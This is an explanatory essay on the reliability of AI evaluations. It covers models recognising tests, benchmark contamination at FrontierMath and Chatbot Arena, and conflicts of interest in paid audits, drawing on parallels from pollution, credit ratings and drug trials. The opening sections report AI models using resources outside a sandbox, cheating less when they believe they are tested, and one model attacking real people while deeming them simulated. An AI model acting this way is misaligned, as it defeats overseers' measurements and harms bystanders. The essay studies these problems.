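A recent improvement in Anthropic's models shows the difficulty. The company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what they can reach, and recorded how often they used files or passwords from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios. Pogorelec reports that the rate was 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5. At face value, this is a great success for the training-target channel.

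The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of runs, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Other companies' models do this too. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

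A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves 1 percent of the time when it recognises a test and 20 percent of the time when it does not. If *r* is the share of cases in which it believes it is in a test, then

misbehaviour rate = *r* × 1% + (1 − *r*) × 20%.

Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 percent of the tasks it takes for tests and 20 percent of the rest. If it recognises 90 percent of an evaluator's tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of 0.9 + 2.0 = 2.9 percent. In ordinary use, the model might mistake only 5 percent of its work for a test, and the rate would be 0.05 + 19.0, or about 19 percent. The evaluator would then understate the problem by a factor of more than six without making any scoring errors. A company could also report steady improvement over several models whose behaviour in use had not changed, if each model was better at spotting tests than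 the last.

That doesn't mean this is what happened with Mythos 5.2. A model can consider whether it is in a test without concluding that it is, and the 96 percent comes from the institute's tests, not from Anthropic's sandbox. It also matters how much the belief changes the model's behaviour, and *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some evidence about that. It describes adding one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with more safeguards, cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. The line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it.

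peralice calls the result very tentative, and it concerns a single task, but it allows a rough check on the sandbox figures. The added line cut cheating to about a fifth of its earlier rate. If recognising a test had the same effect in the sandbox, and Mythos 5 had behaved there as it would anywhere, awareness alone could have reduced the rate from 39 percent to about 8 percent, but not to 3.1 percent. Some of the improvement would then be real. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 almost never fell for most of the deliberate traps in a larger set of tasks, but did exploit an accidental flaw in an ordinary programming task. This would be expected if training had taught the model to avoid traps it can recognise more than to avoid cheating.

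Anthropic could settle the matter but has only partly tried. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the company used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal states, to look for awareness in its audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts, Anthropic linked the model's belief that it was in a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. However, it gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. To find out, it could repeat the same scenarios with that belief strengthened or suppressed, and publish the rate of misbehaviour in each condition.

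Training against tests may itself make models better at recognising them. Sonnet 5, whose sycophancy results improved markedly, also remarked significantly more often than earlier models that it might be in a test. The two changes could easily be unrelated. Because of this risk, though, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased evaluation awareness in their experiments on larger models. Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* also has a section on contamination and "Goodharting", and its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

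The UK institute and Anthropic disagree about why recent models behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two competing explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. The disagreement arose from an incident in July 2026, when Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the hacking test the institute was running.

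In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thought nothing was real, because a model that wrongly decides it is in a test can do real damage.

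## Who owns a commissioned test and who has seen its answers

A company that pays for a test often gets the questions and answers as well as the scores. If it trains a model on them, the model may later answer correctly from memory. Researchers call such training *contamination*, whether or not it is deliberate.

Even without copying answers, the company can benefit from access to the test in ways that competitors who have never seen it cannot. Staff who can run the test whenever they like can compare ten versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. They can study the questions and buy similar ones for training. They can also run the test in several ways and publish only the best result, or only the weakest if the test measures dangerous capabilities and a low score suits the company.

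### FrontierMath

The best-documented dispute over these risks concerns FrontierMath, a mathematics test that OpenAI commissioned from Epoch AI. A company could commission a safety test on the same terms.

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced hundreds of original problems written by expert mathematicians. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2 percent of them. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which includes an account by a mathematician who wrote problems for a later, harder part of the test, explains that each answer had to be a single exact number of at least 20 digits or so. Such answers are easy to grade and nearly impossible to guess, but anyone who has the list of them could get full marks.

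The announcement did not mention that OpenAI had commissioned the problems. The facts came out in stages:

- **November 2024:** Epoch asked OpenAI for permission to name it before announcing the test, but did not get it in time.
- **20 December 2024:** OpenAI presented its o3 model, with a FrontierMath score of over 25 percent. Epoch, which had just received permission, acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper but did not explain who owned the problems or could see them.
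- **January 2025:** After one of Epoch's contractors complained online that contributors had not known about OpenAI's role, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. He acknowledged that OpenAI had "a large fraction of FrontierMath problems and solutions", as Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, reported. Epoch then published the main terms.

Under those terms, set out in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned all 300 problems. It could see every problem and solution, except that Epoch would withhold the solutions to a set of 50 problems it was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

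Besiroglu said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. Epoch later said the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. Both can be true if Epoch could mention a company but not name it. In that case, Epoch could have told every contributor this but did not, which it more or less admitted when it said its communication should have been "more systematic and transparent".

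Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed, only verbally, not to train on the problems. The promise, as he described it, did not cover using the problems to choose between models, and outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept it. OpenAI staff later denied using FrontierMath data to guide o3's development. The AI critic Gary Marcus was not satisfied, and told Meyer's colleague that OpenAI should explain whether it had trained on the material "directly or indirectly".

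The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected to the planned set of 50 problems because OpenAI would see them, even though it would not get the solutions. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. This is a serious weakness, because a company could pay a small team to work out its own answers in a few weeks. Epoch estimates that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days.

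### Two scores for o3

In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public. According to Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, that version scored about 10 percent, less than half of what OpenAI had reported in December.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, it may have given o3 more computing time, and it tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. The different problem sets cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 10 percent on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. Even if the larger set included all 180 earlier problems and all 29 correct answers came from them, o3 would have scored only 16 percent on the earlier set.

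More computing time probably explains much of the rest. Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said the December score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". ARC Prize, which runs another test, said the released o3 was a different model from the one it had tested before the launch. OpenAI's claim may therefore have been accurate, but it described a system that customers could not use.

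OpenAI also reported a higher score than Epoch measured for a smaller model, o3-mini, with 32 percent against Epoch's 11. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch as saying, "We lack full insight into their methods". A company that runs a test itself can choose favourable settings, whether or not it has seen the answers.

### What the held-out problems showed

A *held-out set* is a group of test items withheld from the company whose model is being tested. If the model does much better on items the company has seen than on the held-out set, the company may have trained on the items it saw.

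OpenAI also paid for Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems that Epoch released in July 2025 alongside the original Tiers 1–3. The terms were more precise by the time Epoch tested GPT-5.4 Pro. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20 problems and their solutions from OpenAI, and this dealt with Romer's objection for that tier.

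| Model and problems | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concludes that GPT-5.2 Pro's results gave "no evidence of over-fitting". Epoch also found that neither difference for GPT-5.4 Pro was statistically significant. Both conclusions are fair, but the check is weak. With only 53 held-out solutions in Tiers 1–3, an advantage of less than about 15 percentage points would be indistinguishable from chance. In Tier 4, the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide an advantage on the others.

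A better check would compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's on both the problems OpenAI has seen and the ones it hasn't. The competitor has seen neither group, so the difference between its two scores shows how much easier one group is. If OpenAI's model still did unusually well on the problems OpenAI had seen after allowing for that difference, it would be a much stronger sign of contamination. Epoch tests many companies' models on these problems, so it should be able to publish this comparison without revealing any of the problems.

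By September 2026, memorised answers could no longer plausibly explain the top scores on FrontierMath Tier 4. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the tier, up from a best score of about 5 percent when the tier launched. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that Epoch declared the tier saturated. Astra's score, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98, corresponds to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. If those included the held-out problems, Astra missed at most one of them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 90.2 percent, or 37 of 41, although OpenAI had exclusive access to the problems.

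Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the problem, said that previous models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to his own.

None of this shows whether OpenAI used the problems to guide its research. If a good test helped its staff find better training methods, the resulting model would also do well on held-out problems, because it would be better at mathematics. A held-out set therefore doesn't address this concern, which is the more important one for people who had hoped FrontierMath would give warning of rapid progress without contributing to it.

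### Private tests on a public leaderboard

A company can also get special access to a test that it neither owns nor commissioned. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people type in a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of their contests.

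*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 private versions on the leaderboard between January and March 2025. The study found no private versions from academic laboratories.

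The team entered two identical copies of a model from the AI company Cohere to measure how much luck can inflate the best of several scores. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Many of the team work at Cohere, and the team discloses that the company competes on the leaderboard.

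LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. But a company that publishes the higher score still benefits from that noise. LMArena put the benefit at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. A model with an 11-point lead wins about 51.6 percent of contests instead of half.

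Singh and colleagues' own estimates of the benefit are much larger but inconsistent, at about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Both come from a simulation, and LMArena objected that the team had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. LMArena's figure is a more believable estimate of the gain from luck alone. But if the versions really differ, picking the one that voters like best produces a gain that new votes won't remove. LMArena regards this selection as a useful service to developers, though it is less useful to a reader who takes the score as a measure of general quality.

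The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues call it an unstated policy known to a few companies, while LMArena says it published its rules in March 2024 and lets any developer take part. In an earlier reply, LMArena stressed that it publishes a score only for the version a company releases. That answer disappointed the software developer Simon Willison, because the scores of the other versions stay hidden.

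Access to data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the data from the leaderboard and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7 percent. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent in an experiment, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect on the real leaderboard. But the model improved little on other tasks, which suggests it had learned what scores well on this kind of test.

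Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every private score and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. LMArena promised only that if a company has tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it will mark the published score as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in. This should remove most of the luck from the published score, but readers still won't see the others. A company that tests its own model for dangerous capabilities faces even less of a check, because there are no later votes to correct the figure it chose to publish.

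### Six safeguards compared

| Safeguard | What it does | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | Can reveal memorised answers | Small advantages, and use of the other items to guide research |
| Disclosure of funders and access | Lets readers and contributors judge the conflict of interest | Any actual use of the items |
| Published hash | Proves that the test has not changed since a given date | Leaks, wrong answers and selective reporting |
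| Test run by its maker | Gives every company the same settings | Practice beforehand by a company that holds the items |
| Rotating items | Makes leaked items lose their value quickly | Training on similar items |
| Public release | Gives everyone equal access and lets anyone check the answers | Contamination |

A *hash* is a short code that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly produces a different code. A test's maker can therefore publish the hash immediately and the file years later, and anyone can confirm that the two match. This would settle an accusation that the maker had changed an answer to suit a sponsor. The maker should add random text to the file before computing the hash, because otherwise someone could guess short answers, compute the hash of each guess and see which one matches.

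A test maker that runs its own test can still leak the questions. Most leading models run only on their developer's computers, so the developer receives each question during the test. Singh and colleagues note that companies serving their own models on Chatbot Arena can collect every request sent to them. Epoch avoided this problem when it tested DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, by using another hosting firm for data security. Test makers can't do this when the developer keeps the model's weights private.

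Regularly replacing a test's items is effective but expensive, because someone must keep writing new ones. The new items may also be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes it difficult to tell whether a model has improved. The test's maker can keep some old items to make scores on the two versions comparable, but those are the items most likely to have leaked.

Disclosure takes almost no effort, and Epoch AI has improved its own. Epoch's *Funders* commits it to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. When xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4, Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and published a Tier 4 score of 2 percent. A sponsor that wants credible results should probably accept similar terms and leave a good share of both the questions and the answers with the test's maker.

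### The cost of a secret test

A secret test is also hard for outsiders to check. In June 2026, 19 months after FrontierMath was first announced, Epoch AI released a version that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. By comparison, the questions in Humanity's Last Exam were public, and the outside audit appeared about six months after the test did.

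OpenAI noticed that FrontierMath had more errors than expected, 量子位 reports. Epoch then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find suspicious problems and had mathematicians review them, and OpenAI is listed among Epoch's funders for this audit too. OpenAI's access to the solutions therefore helped improve the test. But a company has a stronger reason to look for errors that lower its model's score than for errors that inflate it, and the competitors who might have looked for errors that inflated OpenAI's scores could not see the problems. It would have been better to give a few independent reviewers confidential access from the start.

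Epoch AI's newer tests have no secret answers. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* began with 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. SafeBench's funder, Schmidt Sciences, gave a grant for the pilot. Anyone can read the problems, and a program can check a proposed solution without a known one to compare it with. Epoch sells access to these programs on uniform, non-exclusive terms, and OpenAI is one of the organisations that have paid in connection with them. Once somebody solves a problem, Epoch publishes the result and removes the problem from the test.

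This works only where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. It could suit some hacking tests, since a program can confirm that an attack worked even if nobody knew about the flaw before. It would not suit a test of practical advice on growing viruses, because checking an answer takes an expert or an experiment, and publishing the questions could be dangerous.

Using public problems doesn't eliminate contamination either. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a test of 68 open problems that requires computer-checkable proofs and has a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. The fixed list and budget prevent a company from announcing its successes and hiding its failures, but Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that part of a solution may already exist in the literature. That had happened in Tier 4, where GPT-5.4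 Pro solved a problem apparently by finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

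## What happens when the company under audit pays the auditor

An AI company usually chooses the evaluators of its models and often pays them. This arrangement is called company-pays, or issuer-pays in the credit rating industry. It creates an obvious conflict of interest, but it is hard to tell how much this changes the findings. AI evaluation is too new to offer much evidence, so the best evidence comes from pollution audits, credit ratings and drug trials.

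### Why an evaluator might go easy on a client

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious problem and can either report it plainly or write something milder. If the evaluator cares only about money, it will write the milder report when

*V* > *q* × *C*,

where *V* is the value of the future business that leniency protects, *q* is the chance that someone exposes the leniency, and *C* is what exposure would cost the evaluator.

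Suppose the evaluator makes a profit of $300,000 a year from one client and hopes to keep that client for four more years. A harsh report would cut the chance of keeping the client by 50 percentage points, so *V* is 0.5 × 4 × $300,000 = $600,000. If exposure would cost the evaluator $5 million in lost work from other clients, leniency is profitable on average when the chance of exposure is below 12 percent.

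The chance of exposure could easily be lower than that. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a rating agency whose dishonest rating comes to light only if the investment is bad and defaults. If good and bad investments are equally common, the chance of exposure is *q* = *e* × *p*, where *e* is the accuracy of the agency's private assessment and *p* is the chance that a bad investment defaults. Suppose the AI evaluator's tests are right 80 percent of the time and an unsafe model has a 10 percent chance of causing a failure that people trace back to the report. Then *q* is 8 percent and the expected cost of leniency is $400,000, which is low enough to make leniency more profitable than honesty. A 20 percent chance of such a failure would raise the expected cost to $800,000 and make honesty more profitable.

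Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell a lie from an honest mistake after a default, which they admit is somewhat extreme. An AI evaluator could often claim an honest mistake, which lowers *q* further. Few evaluators care only about money, and some take no fee from the companies they assess, but *V* can also include access to the next model, which matters to non-profits too.

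In the rating model, the agency gets its fee only if the client publishes the rating. This payment is outcome-contingent, meaning it depends on whether the findings suit the payer. It makes inflated ratings more likely in a boom, when more investors take ratings at face value and a lie is less likely to be discovered. More accurate assessments have mixed effects, because they make a lie easier to catch but also make a good rating worth more to trusting investors.

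One remedy is to charge the client up front, whatever the result. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main rating agencies that required this. In Bolton and colleagues' model, an upfront fee eliminates the incentive to inflate ratings, but they warn that it may also weaken the agency's incentive to do careful work. The fee is less effective when the client can choose a different evaluator next year, because the evaluator still has future business to protect.

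### Choosing among honest reports

Upfront fees also leave the client free to shop around. Suppose a system deserves to fail, but each evaluator has a 10 percent chance of passing it by mistake. If the company hires five independent evaluators and may publish any one report, its chance of obtaining a pass is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^5 = 41 percent.

A company that hires five evaluators and publishes only the most favorable result can benefit from that selection even if all five are entirely honest. A company benefits in the same way when it tests privately and publishes only its best score on a leaderboard.

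How far a reader can trust a published pass depends on how common unsafe systems are and how many evaluators each company hires. Suppose half of all systems are unsafe, and each evaluator independently passes 90 percent of safe systems and 10 percent of unsafe ones. If every company hires one evaluator, 10 percent of published passes belong to unsafe systems. If every company secretly hires five and publishes a pass whenever it gets one, that share rises to 29 percent.

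Readers could allow for this if they knew how many reports the company had commissioned, but often they don't. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* explains that investors who see no rating from an agency don't know whether the rating was bad or the issuer never obtained one, so they can't safely assume the worst. Bolton and colleagues therefore think regulators should require disclosure of every rating an agency produces.

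The 41 percent figure holds only if the evaluators make independent mistakes. If they all run the same tests, they will tend to pass or fail the same systems, and shopping helps the company much less. But a company may not need to pay for five full evaluations, since it can first ask each evaluator about its methods and hire the one whose methods look most favourable. Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, acknowledged in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

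Competition can make this worse. In the rating model, two agencies often serve the market less well than one, even though they supply more information, because issuers get a second chance at a good rating. Becker and Milbourn, in a study cited by Bolton and colleagues, found a pattern that fits this prediction: the quality of corporate bond ratings fell as a third agency, Fitch, became a stronger competitor.

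### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on paid auditors is a randomised experiment in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to hire a certified auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to both the plant and the regulator. The rules already included safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for filing false reports, and could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row.

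Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

In 2009, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, began a two-year trial with the regulator. It covered 473 plants in Gujarat's two largest cities, of which the team placed about half in a new system at random:

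1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900, whatever the audit found.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

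The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges took surprise measurements at a sample of these plants too, so that the researchers could compare the two systems.

Under the old system, in which plants paid their auditors, the auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke. Re-checks found that 59 percent of the plants exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

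| Particulate readings between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their auditors | 73% | 19% |
| Plants in the new system | 39% | 14% |

The re-checks did not find this cluster, so it can't be explained by plants complying as cheaply as possible. They also found more very low readings than the auditors reported. Auditors apparently wrote down narrow passes without measuring, even for plants that would have passed comfortably, because it cost less than taking the readings.

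Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants in the new one, so better auditors choosing to join the new system cannot explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants outside it. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28 percent. The evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence that reporting improved. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The estimate also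 depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants outside the new system, and capping the top 1 percent of all readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those high readings were real.

The regulator's penalties help explain why only the worst plants cleaned up. When its inspectors found a plant up to 1.5 times over a limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10 percent of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 percent. An honest audit therefore carried a high risk of these penalties mainly for the plants furthest above the limit.

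### Which part of the reform worked

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. The sample was too small to test each one separately.

Two findings suggest that checking auditors against an independent measurement produced much of the reforms' effect. First, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the earlier trend, at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. No group kept the other reforms without the bonus, so this estimate assumes that nothing else changed at the same time. Second, auditors who had recently had a re-check at one of the ordinary plants became more accurate at such plants, presumably because they realised that someone might check their work there.

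The parts also depend on one another. If a central pool pays but plants still choose their auditors, auditors have reason to build a reputation for leniency. If nobody checks the work, a randomly assigned auditor can skip the measurements or take a bribe. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, since auditors could have kept the money or passed some of it back to their clients. So supporters of a pooled fund for AI evaluators can't cite Gujarat as evidence that central payment works on its own.

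By a tentative estimate, the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. The effect might have faded after two years, for instance if auditors had started colluding with the people who re-checked them. Gujarat nevertheless adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that leaves neither the regulator nor the auditor any choice. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new rules require someone to double-check the auditors' work. The plants still pay for their audits, but the price is fixed and they cannot choose the auditor.

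### Credit ratings

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge investors for their ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and S&P followed in July 1974. For four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds while only Moody's charged the issuers.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, Moody's gave the same bond a higher rating on average. Afterwards the difference disappeared because S&P's ratings rose. The average rise was about 20 percent of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. It reduced the interest an issuer paid by about 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year for an average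 bond in the sample.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating, as the leniency model predicts. But higher ratings are not necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers, relative to agencies that investors paid. Perhaps the fees paid for better analysis, or issuers shared more information with an agency they had hired. If so, the earlier ratings may have been too harsh. But better information doesn't easily explain why ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greater, unless those bonds also got most of the extra attention.

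The conflict was probably much stronger for the mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. These were bonds backed by bundles of home loans, and a few banks arranged most of them. In a sample of securities backed by subprime loans, 12 arrangers accounted for 80 percent of the deals, according to figures Bolton and colleagues take from the US securities regulator, so an agency that upset one of them could lose a lot of business. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006. In April 2007, an analyst at one of the main agencies wrote in an email that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

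Bolton and colleagues also cite studies which found that the agencies often adjusted the results of their own risk models, in ways that tended to raise ratings. The agencies rated large issuers more favourably than small ones, and their ratings were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom. Duflo and colleagues mention a study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of complex debt securities. The team that monitored ratings after their release made more accurate judgements than the team that issued them and dealt with the business side, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades.

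Leniency was only part of the failure. S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that the agency's data and assumptions had led it to underestimate the losses significantly. That explanation was convenient for S&P, but the loans were new and the agencies had little history to go on. Evaluators of a new kind of AI model face a similar problem.

Charging investors for credit ratings again would not necessarily solve the problem. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises an experiment in which participants' ratings favoured their investor clients' positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who would presumably have noticed it.

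### Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64 percent of sponsored ones would.

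An older review of 30 studies, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, reported an odds ratio of 4.05 for outcomes that favoured the sponsor. This ratio looks much larger, partly because odds ratios exaggerate differences in the rates of common outcomes. From the same starting point of 50 percent, it would mean a rate of about 80 percent.

Neither review found that sponsored studies used poorer methods by the usual standards. In the Cochrane review, sponsored studies were more likely to use satisfactory blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions were less likely to agree with their results.

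The bias may therefore enter before the trial starts or after it ends. The routes that the Cochrane team identified include how a sponsor frames the question, designs the study, selects the results to report and words the conclusion (Medical Xpress, 2017). The older review suggests that companies may often have tested their drugs against an unsuitable alternative and left unfavourable results unpublished.

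The studies in these reviews were not randomly assigned sponsors, so some of the difference may have causes other than bias. For example, a company has good reason to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. It had too little data to tell whether sponsorship affects what studies report about a product's harms, which would have been the closest parallel to a safety evaluation.

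The drug evidence points to a limit of the Gujarat reform. A second technician can catch a false pollution reading, but repeating a drug trial with the same design would not reveal that the sponsor had chosen a weak comparison. An AI company could also commission a careful test of the wrong risk, or give the evaluator a scaffold that makes a dangerous model look harmless. Someone other than the company would need to review both the choice of test and how it was run.

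### When paid auditors stay honest

Some auditors in Gujarat reported accurately even under the old system. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had hired to audit them. Fifteen reported less pollution than the re-checks found, though the difference was statistically significant for only seven. The other two showed no significant bias. The worst firm under-reported pollution by 1.5 standard deviations.

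Surprisingly, honest firms survived in a market where most clients wanted a pass, and they seem to have earned more than the others. A firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy charged about 12 percent more for an audit than one at the 25th, though with only 17 firms this could easily be chance. Its clients also faced 22 percent fewer costly penalties, such as closure orders, a statistically significant difference.

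Clean plants probably hired strict auditors to signal that they were clean. The head of the regulator said that the board knew which auditors were good, so it took their reports seriously. Reputation can therefore reward honesty if the people who read the reports know which auditors to trust. But it mostly helped the clean plants, and dirtier plants could still hire lenient auditors.

The threat of punishment deterred auditors less than the rules suggested it would. An auditor that filed a false report could lose its certificate, and the regulator could void its reports for other plants. In the leniency model, *C* was high. But hardly anyone repeated the auditors' measurements, so *q* and the expected penalty for lying were both close to zero. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar finding from hospitals in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption in purchasing only when the chance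 of an audit was reasonably high.

Legal liability works the same way. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the scandal at its client Enron, so an auditor whose failures are exposed can lose its whole business. That risk did not prevent the failure, and Congress then put the auditors of public companies under an oversight board. Liability is probably a weaker deterrent to leniency when failures are rare and hard to trace, as catastrophic AI failures are.

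### How AI evaluation differs

Evidence from these markets probably indicates the direction of the effect in AI auditing, but not its size. One difference is that Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, so a re-check could prove a report false. AI has no agreed equivalent. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that US states and the federal government have yet to settle or harmonise the criteria that outside evaluators would apply. An AI evaluator can therefore be lenient without writing anything false, which makes the leniency hard to expose. For instance, it could run too few trials or call a risk "moderate" when a stricter evaluator would call it "high".

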